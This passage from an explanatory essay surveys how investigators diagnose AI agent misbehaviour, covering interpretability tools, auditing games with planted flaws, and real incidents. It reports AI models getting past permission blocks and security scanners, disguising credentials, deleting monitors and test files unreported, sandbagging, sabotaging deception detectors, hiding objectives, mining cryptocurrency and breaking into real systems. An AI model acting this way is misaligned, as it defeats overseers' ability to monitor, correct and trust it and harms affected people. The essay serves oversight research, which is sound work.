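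Here a is the activation at one word of the prompt, ā is the average activation over many prompts, and d is the feature's direction. The vector g is the gradient of the loss, which measures how much a small change in each activation would raise or lower the loss. The loss is lower when the model assigns the answer a higher probability. A feature gets a high score if it is unusually active and makes the answer more likely.

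For example, suppose a feature is 3 units above its average and the loss falls by 0.2 for each unit. Then δ is 0.6. Returning the feature to its average should raise the loss by about 0.6, which would make the answer about 45% less likely, since e^(−0.6) is roughly 0.55.

This calculation would also pick up features that make any fluent answer more likely. Dupre la Tour and Mossing therefore had the model answer the same prompt repeatedly, paired bad answers with acceptable ones, and subtracted the acceptable answer's score from the bad answer's. Because both answers follow the same prompt, the feature was equally active before each, so the difference shows how much more it increases the likelihood of the bad answer.

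The researchers first tried this on a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on inaccurate health information, using 35 pairs of answers. They then used 148 pairs from a model that sometimes wrongly endorsed users' beliefs. In each case, they tested the 100 highest-scoring features by strengthening or suppressing them and having GPT-5 grade the new answers. More of these features changed the behaviour than when they chose features only by how much their activity differed between a misaligned model and an aligned one.

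The same feature came first in both cases. Strengthening it in an aligned model increased misalignment by 53% and inappropriate endorsement by 40%. It was most active on heated political writing, and the researchers called it "provocative". The increases are real evidence that the feature causes misaligned behavior, but they don't quite show a motive. The feature might make a model write in an extreme style that leads to harmful content, even if the model has none of the aims that "misaligned" suggests.

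The method could help with the deleted monitor. When the investigator restarted the agent just after step 27, it deleted the module in 42 of 50 runs and left it alone in eight. A developer could compare the two groups as matched pairs. If a feature for slow code promoted deletion and a feature for surveillance did not, the speed explanation would be more plausible. But the score is only an approximation, and it can be badly wrong when a feature's effect changes sharply with its strength. Dupre la Tour and Mossing also averaged over many prompts to reduce noise, which is difficult when there is only one episode.

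### Changing the activity directly

The check that Dupre la Tour and Mossing used is called steering. Researchers add or subtract a chosen direction in the model's activations while it writes, and see how its behaviour changes. They can take the direction from a feature or calculate it by comparing activations on two sets of prompts. To find a direction for evaluation awareness, for example, they can subtract the average activations on ordinary prompts from those on prompts that mention a test.

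Steering is like a counterfactual rerun in which the investigator edits the model's internals, and the edit can likewise change more than intended. When Anthropic suppressed evaluation awareness in Opus 4.5, misaligned behaviour increased modestly in its automated tests. Suppressing random features had a similar but weaker effect, so some of the increase came from disturbing the model in general. An investigator who leaves out the random comparison could mistake the effect of that disturbance for evidence of a motive.

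This affects how we should interpret a better-known result. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misalignment in Anthropic's existing tests, but showed it about 8% of the time after researchers suppressed its awareness of being tested. The article concludes that the tests had been measuring evaluation awareness. That is probably largely right, but the Opus 4.5 results suggest that evaluation awareness may not account for all of the eight-point increase.

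### Turning activity into text

Features come with short labels, which an investigator has to assemble into an account. A newer approach produces sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model under study together. One copy, the activation verbalizer, describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The training rewards both copies when the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

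A description that leaves out something important gives the second copy less information, so training should favour informative descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions did become more informative, but nothing in the training directly rewards them for being true or readable. Anthropic warns that a verbalizer can invent details, including ones that were never in the conversation. The company considers a concept well supported when it keeps appearing, especially at several points in the text.

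Other tools, such as the Jacobian lens, read out single concepts. The lens converts the activations at each layer into likely words, using an average over many positions in text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions are noisy enough to corrupt the average. Their improved version mostly works by discarding groups of activations that give poor readings.

### What the tools found in Claude Mythos Preview

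Anthropic used features, steering and a verbalizer to investigate early versions of Claude Mythos Preview, whose overzealous behaviour had alarmed its testers. The table separates what the tools showed from what the company inferred.

| What the model did | What the tools registered | What Anthropic inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Searched a system for login credentials it didn't have, after the user insisted that it had done the task before | Features for security risks and unsafe code; verbalizer text about extracting secrets | The model was aware that this might be unsafe or cross a boundary, but there was no clear evidence that it knew it was wrong |
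| Planned a way around a block on a dangerous permission | Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violations; verbalizer text presenting the plan as legitimate | The model knew it was getting around a check but didn't think this was wrong |
| Came across the answers to a task and made its own result look less suspicious | Features for rationalisation and strategic manipulation; verbalizer text about plausible deniability | The model regarded its excuse as somewhat disingenuous |
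| Deleted a test file despite an instruction not to modify test files, and didn't report it | A feature for self-aware rule-breaking; verbalizer text about a grader | The model was thinking about how a grader would judge the deletion |

The permission case shows why using two kinds of tool can be better than using one. The features alone looked like evidence of deliberate concealment, since the model's text never mentioned secrecy or evasion. The verbalizer's output suggested that the model thought the task required the workaround. Anthropic's explanation fits the results from both tools, but it depends on the verbalizer being right that the model thought its plan was legitimate. Rerunning the episode with an explicit statement that nobody may bypass the block would test that explanation.

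In the case of the deleted test file, the tools gave conflicting results. The verbalizer produced text about a grader at roughly 10% of positions, but Anthropic found no autoencoder feature for awareness of a grader. The company trusted the verbalizer and suspected that the autoencoder was too small to have learned one. This explanation is plausible but would be hard to disprove without another method. Anthropic also didn't test whether thoughts about a grader affected the deletion.

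A feature that is active during an action can make that action less likely. When Anthropic greatly strengthened the "unsafe and risky code" feature in the credentials case, the model searched for credentials much less, often because it refused outright. In other contexts, strengthening features of this kind made the bad action more likely. So if a feature for wrongdoing is active while an agent deletes its monitor, the feature might have contributed to the deletion or nearly prevented it, and an investigator can find out which only by steering the feature.

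Anthropic also studied destructive actions, such as the model deleting files that a user hadn't asked it to delete. Researchers cut real transcripts just before the action and had the model continue under different steering. Adding a direction for feeling peaceful or relaxed made the model think less and act destructively more often. Directions for frustration, paranoia and caution had the opposite effect. Anthropic suspects that the negative emotions make the model stop and consider the risks. These experiments explain some of the carelessness, but steering agents towards paranoia to prevent it might well create other problems.

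Dramatic feature labels can be misleading. In one case during training, a software fault left the model without the deletion tool it needed, so it emptied the files instead. This was a valid solution, but a feature that Anthropic had named "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active. A reviewer who saw only that name might have suspected something much worse.

### Suspicions that the model doesn't write down

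Internal tools may be especially useful for detecting evaluation awareness, because investigators usually look for it in the model's text. In Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview, 83.0% of the model's turns showed no sign of it, 9.4% were ambiguous and 7.6% showed it in some form. In most of that last group, the model hadn't mentioned a test, and the evidence came from the verbalizer. Investigators who exclude runs in which a model writes that it may be in a test, as they did in the funding email study, could therefore miss most of the runs with evaluation awareness.

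As a control, Anthropic applied the same method to 465 real coding sessions with about 2,700 turns and found signs of evaluation awareness in only seven turns. This suggests that the verbalizer doesn't report such signs indiscriminately. But a second tool, a direction calculated from prompts about tests, agreed only weakly with the verbalizer, so the 7.6% figure could be quite inaccurate.

Suppressing evaluation awareness in an early version of Mythos Preview made it moderately more willing to help people misuse it, but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. Investigators therefore can't assume that a model that suspects a test would otherwise have behaved much worse, and have to check this for each kind of behaviour.

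### Anthropic's assessment in December 2026

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives two reasons why Anthropic now wants these tools for present-day investigations. First, models are doing more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Second, investigations often depend on what a model was thinking when it acted, which the transcript may not contain.

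Lindsey's team has moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely, which has proved difficult. Translating internal activity into text has been more successful, and tools that do this now underlie monitors that Anthropic runs on models in use. But Lindsey writes that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Investigators could wrongly conclude that a confused model is dangerous if a tool reports a motive that isn't there, or that a dangerous model is safe if the tool misses one. Real incidents usually leave no independent record of the model's thoughts to check the tools against, so researchers measure the tools' accuracy on models in which they have deliberately planted a flaw.

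## Tests in which the right answer is known

Anthropic searched Claude Mythos 5's training for the cause of the biased reasoning the model showed in a real incident, but could not identify a single root cause. There may not have been one, or the investigators may have missed it, and nobody can check which. An investigator could review a hundred such incidents without learning how often their conclusions were right. Practising on misbehaviour that models show by themselves, as *Model Incrimination* does in its six test environments, has the same drawback.

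A model organism is a model deliberately trained to have a particular flaw, so the people who trained it know what investigators should find. In an auditing game, one group trains a model organism and gives it to a second group, which has to find out what is wrong with it.

### A model that played to its grader

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game built around reward models, AI systems that imitate human judgement to score a chatbot's answers during training. The company invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high marks to any recipe that contains chocolate. It used made-up documents to teach Claude 3.5 Haiku that reward models make these errors, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited errors it had not been trained to exploit, which is good evidence that it was pursuing high scores and had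 not just learned 47 separate habits. Anthropic also trained it never to admit that it was pursuing high scores.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing how Anthropic had trained it. After exploring freely, each team received one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its root cause and list all the model's other behaviours with the same cause. Three teams succeeded. The team that failed was the only one without access to a sample of the training data.

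The breakthrough came when the teams found the small set of documents in that data about reward model errors, because they could then read the full list of errors or prompt the model for it. On the best team, one researcher found the documents after 90 minutes by using a sparse autoencoder to look for suspicious features. The teams had also found many clues by other means. The model put chocolate in sushi, rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy, and sometimes revealed that it was avoiding any mention of reward models.

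Anthropic later found that an ordinary search of the training data for text about AI systems with worrying behaviour turned up the same documents just as effectively as the autoencoder, so the result favoured white-box methods less than it first appeared to. The autoencoder was more useful when the starting point was one odd action, such as putting chocolate in an omelette recipe. Searching the data for a chocolate omelette returns only recipes, but the features active while the model wrote the recipe included some about reward model errors, and switching those on and off showed that they caused the model to add chocolate. Someone investigating a flagged episode also starts from one odd action, so this smaller result may matter more than the 90-minute one.

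Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from a game with four teams, and notes that a real flaw may not come with a small set of documents that explains it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a copy of the model so that others could test their own methods on it (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*).

### An automated investigator that talked itself out of the answer

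Anthropic later set AI agents the same problem. A single agent with chat, data search and interpretability tools solved it 13% of the time. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised this to 42%. All three human teams with access to the data had solved it, though three teams are too few for a precise comparison. Anthropic had used the problem while developing the agents, which may have inflated their scores. The agents' main weakness was fixating on early ideas.

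In a transcript that Anthropic published, the agent instead kept investigating after it had nearly found the answer. At turn 30 it blamed a commercial bias. By turn 132 it had searched the training data, found an invented study of reward model bias, and concluded that documents like it had taught the model its habits, which was close to the truth. It continued for another 650 turns. At turn 738 it noticed the habits in conversations about beekeeping, sewing and coin collecting, subjects that it thought no study of reward models would cover. It decided, with 95% confidence, that the training data must contain coordinated fabrications across almost all human knowledge.

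A simpler explanation for the spread to new subjects is that a model pursuing high scores will do what it expects the grader to reward, whether the topic is beekeeping or tax. The spread was the agent's best evidence for a general motive, but the agent treated it as evidence against the documents it had already found. Its report listed more than 139 behaviours, compared with the 52 that Anthropic had planted, and some of the entries were not behaviours. A lenient grader might still have passed the report, since the invented studies were listed as one of several causes. But the report never said that the model was trying to please a reward model. A human investigator could make the same mistake, which is another reason to write predictions down in advance.

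### Fifty-six models with something to hide

A test with one planted flaw can't show which tools work in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models covering 14 behaviours, including inventing citations, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and praising only users who work at Anthropic. They planted each behaviour in some models with documents describing it and in others with conversations demonstrating it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a milder method or a stronger one that also penalised confessions directly.

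The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most versions it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the researchers counted a success if any guess matched the planted behaviour.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text, with a helper AI writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
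| Having the model finish an answer already begun, with a helper | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations from an automated test program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best text-only tools beat every white-box tool, but mainly because the helper wrote varied prompts and returned all the results at once. Without the helper, the agent hardly used its tools. It never tried the raw-text tool in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

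White-box tools found some useful evidence that the agent then failed to use. For a model that cheated on programming tests, an autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, yet the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. Honesty steering misled the agent, because the steered models often reported faults they didn't have and the agent then investigated them. The tools helped when the agent could follow up a lead. It identified a model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs by chatting and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder, though it did so in 15 of 16 with each of two text-only tools.

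These results may understate how useful white-box tools are in investigating incidents. The autoencoder and two of the other tools read the model's activity on 50 general questions, whereas an investigator of a flagged episode can read it at the moment of the suspicious act. The agent was also far weaker than the best models of late 2026, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may need less help.

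The way researchers had planted a behaviour mattered as much as the tools. Averaged over tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained on documents with the milder secrecy training, and 22.2% of the time on models trained on demonstrations with the stronger kind. Secrecy training explains only part of this gap. Even after the stronger version, the agent succeeded in 82.6% of runs when it used the raw-text tool on document-trained models, while no tool raised its success rate on demonstration-trained models by more than 2.1 percentage points over plain chat. A model trained on thousands of descriptions of its own behaviour can repeat them when it continues a piece of text, but demonstrations don't supply such descriptions.

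An agent that learned from its training tasks to delete slow modules would probably resemble the second kind, since nobody would have written a document about the habit. Even those models may be too easy a test. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that training on a narrow subject biases a model's activity even on random text, and that adding the difference from the original model back into its activity produces writing that resembles the training data. Flaws that arise gradually over long and varied training may not leave such readable traces.

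*AuditBench* is also easier than incident review in two ways. Its scoring allows the agent several guesses, but a reviewer who offered ten possible motives for a deleted monitor would not have settled anything. And all 56 models had a planted flaw, so the benchmark can't show how often the agent would report a flaw in a model that had none.

### When some of the models are innocent

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the UK AI Security Institute gave a team five models in a game where false accusations counted as errors. Two of the models hid their abilities on some tests unless the input contained a secret trigger. The other three were innocent, but the trainers had given two of them distracting habits, such as using many double negatives or switching languages while reasoning.

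After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, prompting the models and measuring their internal activity, the team classified one model of the five correctly. It gave each innocent model a probability above 90% of sandbagging. It also wrote that it was confident that only one model, called Cedar, should be deployed, and Cedar was a sandbagger. (Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated its stated confidence.)

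Cedar was hard to catch because its trainers had taught it to copy the answers of a smaller, weaker model. When asked how many musical instruments were in a list that included five trombones, it answered eight. With the trigger, it correctly answered eleven. Nothing in the wrong answer looks deliberate, because a weaker model would make this kind of error.

The team then had 80 more hours and permission to train the models. Training Cedar on a single correct demonstration raised its scores so much that the team reversed its verdict on that model. The team also cleared one of the innocent models, but lost confidence in its correct verdict on the other sandbagger. It finished with two right out of five, slightly worse than chance. Later analysis suggested that the team would have caught the other sandbagger with enough time to train it on the right test. Training also improved some innocent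 models' scores, so an improvement doesn't prove that a model had been holding back.

Of these games, this one comes closest to testing whether people can tell deliberate failure from honest failure, and they did badly at it. But there was only one team of investigators, and their opponents had designed the models to fool them. The sandbagging models had also learned to underperform through direct training, without reasoning about it, so there was no incriminating chain of thought to find. It is debatable whether these models "knew" what they were doing.

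Picking the tampered model out of a pair should be easier than judging a single model. In *Who's the Evil Twin?*, Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models that performed almost identically on ordinary tasks, and tampered with one model in each pair. In the first of six rounds, the tampered model was an image classifier that labelled any picture containing a small red triangle as a truck. The best method altered images slightly to mislead the models and compared how badly each did. It picked the right model 82% of the time, and every time once a hint let the investigators concentrate on trucks. Adding random noise to the images gave 58% and another method gave 43%, compared with 50% for guessing. Even the best method never revealed that the triangle was the trigger.

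With language models, the investigators usually needed a hint to find anything. In one round, the tampered model had learned to claim that incurable diseases could be cured. After a hint to ask for stories about a person with cancer, the investigators noticed that this model wrote happy endings more often, but they didn't work out what was wrong with it. The exception was a round in which they extracted hidden instructions from a model's system prompt without help. The language models were small, and the study reports these rounds mostly as observations rather than success rates. Still, the dependence on hints is mildly encouraging for incident review, where the alert is a strong hint about where to look.

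*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) comes closest to providing a usable false alarm rate. AI companies let customers train their own versions of a model, and some customers use this to remove its safeguards with data in which no single example looks harmful. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 examined the training data, compared the model before and after training, ran tests, and gave each training job a risk score from 0 to 10. It audited eight malicious jobs and five innocent ones 20 times each, and flagged the malicious jobs in 56.2% of their audits at a false alarm rate of 1%.

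Only 100 audits were of innocent jobs, so a 1% false-alarm rate means one false alarm. A threshold strict enough to avoid it cuts detection from 56.2% to 6.2%. A smaller set of tools caught 45.3% with no false alarms, so it is the safer choice on this evidence. But five innocent jobs are too few to show how either set would perform on thousands of real ones. Some of the alarms may also have been partly justified, since innocent training can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards.

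If the 1% false accusation rate also applied to customers' jobs, and 2% of those jobs were malicious, then 1,000 jobs would include 20 malicious ones. The agent would catch about 11 of them and wrongly accuse about 10 of the 980 innocent ones, so almost half of its accusations would be false.

Access to the training data again made a large difference. At the same false alarm rate, questioning the models alone caught 1.4% of malicious audits, and reading the data alone caught 23.1%.

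### A person working from an agent's transcripts

The best result in any of these games came from combining a human investigator with an AI one. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work and kept two innocent versions for comparison. An AI agent put the models through simulated situations and produced about 2,100 transcripts. Sam Bowman, who does this job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to classify the five models. He classified all five correctly, putting the probability that a model was a saboteur above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each innocent model.

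The agent's final report and average scores singled out only one of the three saboteurs, so a company that read only the report would have missed the other two. The agent had nearly always noticed the sabotage in individual transcripts. But the innocent versions also misbehaved erratically, more than Anthropic's released models do, and the incriminating cases no longer stood out once the agent averaged its scores and summarised its findings. Bowman found these cases by opening the transcripts with the highest scores.

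The saboteurs were fairly easy to detect because Treutlein and colleagues had not trained them to hide from an audit, and one of them wrote in its reasoning about its "actual hidden goal". Reading the most suspicious transcripts would probably have worked much less well against the UK team's models, whose reasoning contained no such clues.

One of the transcripts closely resembles the case of the deleted monitor. A user asked a saboteur to repair a service that checked AI outputs and kept crashing because it ran out of memory. The model emptied the lists of phrases that the service used to detect deception and self-preservation, then reported that it had simplified the detector and fixed the problem. A reviewer who had only this transcript could take the change for a crude, hurried repair, since a detector with nothing to look for would use less memory. Bowman had to decide whether the model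 was a saboteur, and he could use everything else it had done, so he didn't have to rule out that explanation.

### One act, two models

In a game like this, the known answer is which model is the saboteur. That doesn't show a reviewer whether the model broke a particular piece of code on purpose, because a model trained to sabotage will also make honest mistakes. When Treutlein and colleagues had a grader look for flaws that might indicate subtle sabotage, it found some in the innocent models' work too.

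Anthropic's 2025 game was a partial exception, because teams had to explain a given behaviour. But they knew that something was wrong with the model, they could watch it repeat the behaviour as often as they liked, and the explanation was in its training. They never had to decide whether the model knew, when it added the chocolate, that the user wouldn't want it.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* proposes a test that would supply the missing right answer by using one model that acts knowingly and another that does the same thing by mistake. Investigators write a report on each model, and a third party, such as a separate AI judge, reads the reports. The investigators pass only if their evidence incriminates the first model and not the second. The post gives no result for its rough version of the test, which involves a misspelled payment address, and nobody else appears to have published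 one.

That rough version also shows how hard it is to build a matching innocent case. If swapping the addresses in the second model's transcript also changed the user's request, that model paid the person it had been told to pay and made no mistake. An investigator could then tell the two cases apart by comparing the payment with the request, without learning anything about what either model knew. The test would also have to hide the guilty model's secret instructions from investigators, although in a real incident the system prompt is one of the first things they would read.

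Anthropic's 2025 game suggests a better way to build such a test, since training on documents gave a model false beliefs about reward models. Researchers could use the same technique to convince one agent that a certain kind of monitoring module is obsolete, and train another to remove any module that reports on it. Both agents would then delete the same file after the same request. They would need similar amounts of training and a few irrelevant quirks each, as in the UK game. Otherwise, investigators might just detect which model had been trained on unusual documents. The researchers would also have to confirm that the first agent held the false belief, for example by checking that it leaves the module alone when told the module is in use.

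With enough such pairs, investigators could estimate the error rates needed for Bayes' rule. Suppose they accused 60% of the guilty models and 5% of the innocent ones. An accusation would then multiply the odds of misalignment by 12, raising its probability from 2% to about 20%. If they accused 20% of the innocent models, an accusation would raise it only to about 6%. The false accusation rate therefore matters most, and measuring it takes many innocent models. By the rule of three, investigators would have to clear about 60 of them without a single false accusation to show that the rate was probably below 5%. None of the games above that used language models had more than five innocent models or training jobs.

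## What AI companies and outside evaluators found in real use

Real incidents have no known correct answer against which to check an investigator's conclusions, but companies have begun to publish counts of alerts and accounts of individual incidents. OpenAI published one of the largest counts.

### A thousand alerts in five months

In March 2026, IT Brief UK reported results from the first five months of OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents. The monitor had covered tens of millions of episodes. It raised moderate-severity alerts for about 1,000 conversations, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the system. It raised no alerts for real conversations at the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming.

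"Tens of millions" could mean 20 million or 90 million, so the rate of moderate alerts was between one in 20,000 and one in 90,000. There were about seven of these alerts a day, few enough for a small team to read with some care.

By the rule of three, seeing no top-level alerts in 20 million episodes puts their true rate below about one in seven million. This limit applies only to alerts, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure how much its monitor misses in real traffic. Its best evidence that the monitor misses little was that it had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately. If there were ten such reports, a monitor that missed a quarter of these cases would still have about a 6% chance of catching all ten. Employees also report only what they notice, and the monitor may miss the same subtle behaviour that they do.

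The published figures don't include how many of the 1,000 alerts were tests, how many of the rest the reviewers upheld, or how often two reviewers agreed. This information matters most for judging the reviewers. Without it, readers can't tell whether the reviewers confirmed a handful of cases of real misbehaviour or several hundred.

In one case, an agent met an "Access is denied" error. It tried several ways around the restriction and disguised what it was doing, then switched to an approach that was allowed. OpenAI found that the wording of its own instructions had encouraged this behavior. New wording made similar incidents rarer but did not end them, so the instructions were only part of the cause. OpenAI said it had seen no evidence of motives beyond the task, such as self-preservation.

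### Rates at Anthropic and in outside tests

Anthropic's nearest equivalent is in its August 2026 risk report. According to a blog post on the report's security content (ai.rud.is, 2026), the company's monitor covers roughly half of the text its internal agents process. A second stage filters out false positives and sends about 50 episodes a week to researchers for manual review.

Fifty episodes a week would add up to about 1,100 over five months, close to OpenAI's total. The match probably means little, because each figure depends on where the company sets its threshold and perhaps on how much its staff have time to read. Even at the online workers' pace of about 25 minutes per transcript, 50 episodes would take one person 21 hours a week.

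Anthropic has published one piece of direct evidence that human reviewers make mistakes in this kind of work. Its automated checks flag training environments in which a model could cheat, and a person then decides whether each flag is correct. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in training for longer. These reviewers were judging training tasks rather than an agent's motives, and the company gives no error rate. Still, a monitoring team that wrongly dismissed alerts in the same way would appear to have very little misbehaviour to deal with.

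Searching old transcripts is another way to find what monitors missed. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity exercises and found three break-ins to real systems. Anthropic had overlooked a group of transcripts with internet access, and a fourth break-in was found there in August. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first pass filtered for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) that had them. This search found the same four break-ins and nothing else as severe.

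Finding the four known incidents again was a useful but small positive control. It can't show whether Claude would recognise an unfamiliar kind of break-in.

A single exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, produced a very different rate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs (21%), and that these actions affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, and Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off.

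Serious misbehaviour can be extremely rare across everything a company's models do and still be common in a particular kind of task, so four incidents in 481 million transcripts is consistent with nine in 43 runs. A reviewer who needs a starting probability for Bayes' rule should take it from episodes like the one under review, because an average over all of a company's traffic could be wrong by a factor of thousands.

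METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, an attempt to collect cases from across the industry, lists 44 in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. METR found 18 in its own tests of models' abilities, took 24 from public documents, and received two anonymously from companies. In 25 of the incidents, the agent both went beyond its task and was deceptive about it. In five, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look.

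Of the 24 public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. None came from Google DeepMind, which has published staged tests of its Gemini models in its own code. The split mostly reflects which companies publish detailed accounts. METR says that many of the public descriptions had too little detail to grade easily, and that it can't rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or didn't disclose. METR also used Claude Opus 4.7 to score the incidents' severity, including seven that involved Opus 4.7 itself.

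### Who outside the companies saw the evidence

In its August report, Anthropic raised its misalignment risk rating from "very low" to "low". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company attributed the change to recent disclosures about cybersecurity tests, but said its own arguments probably still supported "very low". Anthropic also had Claude Mythos 5 review the report, with access to internal chat channels, documents and code. Mythos 5 may have noticed things that outsiders could not, but it was also the model involved in the most worrying of the incidents.

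METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) says that the review was relatively lightweight and that the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could therefore test Anthropic's reasoning but could not check its reading of a transcript. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

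Other reviewers were given more material. METR (2026) received the unredacted version of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. To review a different part of the August report, on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, it received a private version and extensive internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

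Readers could not always follow the argument, even when evaluators had more access. Anthropic cut from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. If a company did the same in a review of an incident, outsiders could not repeat METR's analysis and would have to trust its judgement.

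### Results posted to the wrong place

In July 2026, OpenAI described an incident involving an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. The model was competing in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and had found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post the results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's instructions were to submit them on GitHub. The model followed the contest's instructions. It spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions on outside access, where earlier models had given up, and posted its work publicly.

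OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says the company quickly closed the submission. Other contestants had already seen it, and six later records cite it.

The model may have posted publicly by mistake, since it had conflicting instructions and could have lost track of one. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long runs. The hour the model spent getting past the restrictions is harder to excuse, because they were there specifically to block outside access. But if the model thought it was supposed to submit on GitHub, it might have mistaken the block for a technical fault.

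Two reruns would help separate these explanations. Investigators could remove the contest's line about GitHub to see whether the conflict caused the posting. They could also repeat the Slack instruction just before the model submits. If the model still posted publicly, forgetting would be a poor explanation. OpenAI published no such comparison and did not explain how it first noticed the submission.

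In another case, the same model found that other systems had submitted private solutions to the problem it was working on and tried to recover them. A security scanner detected a login credential and blocked the attempt. The model disguised the credential and tried again. It wrote in its reasoning, and in comments to the user, that it was doing this to avoid the scanner.

The model therefore knew that it was circumventing a safeguard, and it did so openly. Its written reasoning may not show whether it thought its user would object. An agent that expected approval would mention the workaround, and so might one that never considered whether the user would approve. OpenAI treated both cases as serious enough to pause the model's internal use.

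### An alert from a firewall

Sometimes a network security tool raises the alarm, rather than software that reads transcripts. While a team linked to Alibaba was training an agent called ROME, the cloud provider's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers, including traffic typical of cryptocurrency mining. The team first treated this as an ordinary security problem, such as a break-in or a faulty network setting, according to its paper, *Let It Flow* (2025).

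But the violations came back at irregular intervals over several training runs. When the team compared the firewall's timestamps with its training records, the traffic matched episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The agent had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside machine and diverted computing power to mining, though it had not been instructed to do either.

The matching timestamps are good evidence that the agent did the mining, because the firewall's log was independent of anything the agent wrote, but they are no evidence of why it did so. The team described the behaviour as a side effect of training an agent to use tools freely. That is plausible, but mining has no obvious use in a coding task. To test for a motive, investigators could restart the agent from just before it began mining and vary whether extra computing power or money could help with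 its task.

### A verdict that changed in two months

Anthropic began reviewing its cybersecurity transcripts on July 23, 2026, and had identified three incidents by the next day. Its first verdict, published six days later, relied heavily on what the models had written about being in a simulation. The assessment that replaced it in September added evidence from questioning copies of the model, doing reruns with edited evidence, and examining the model's internals.

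Anthropic examined what Claude Mythos 5 knew when it decided to upload malicious software by pausing the transcript at many points and asking the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to the upload, it acknowledged in about 88% of answers that they might. About 180 actions later, it did so in about 15%, and by the time it published the package, the rate was near zero. A reviewer who asked only about the moment of the harmful act would have concluded that the model had no idea its actions might affect real systems.

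The answers also depended on who the model thought would read them. It acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time when asked normally and 27% when told its answer was a private note. When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%.

Next, the researchers edited the evidence in front of the model just before it committed to the upload. With signs that the internet was real, the model wrote that the target might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%. Its actions barely changed, and it still went outside the exercise in about 45% of runs. Only a line stating outright that the machine was live on the public internet stopped the upload by the original route. Even then, the model looked for a simulated way to do it in 22% of runs.

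These results count against the innocent explanation, since a model that attacked only because it believed it was in a simulation should have attacked less once it doubted that. They fit recklessness better, but they also fit what Anthropic calls momentum. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped the model 90% of the time when given immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time when given three turns earlier. The reruns started from a transcript that already contained the model's earlier steps, so they may have partly measured a tendency to continue whatever the transcript shows.

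Anthropic says it trusts a model's written reasoning and answers to questions more than reruns and internal readings, because researchers have the most experience interpreting the first two. The July incident gives reason to question that preference. The model's reasoning also misled Anthropic's new reasoning-based monitors, which missed the incident in a test because the model described a simulation and they treated its actions as harming nobody.

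### Six days with 1,300 transcripts

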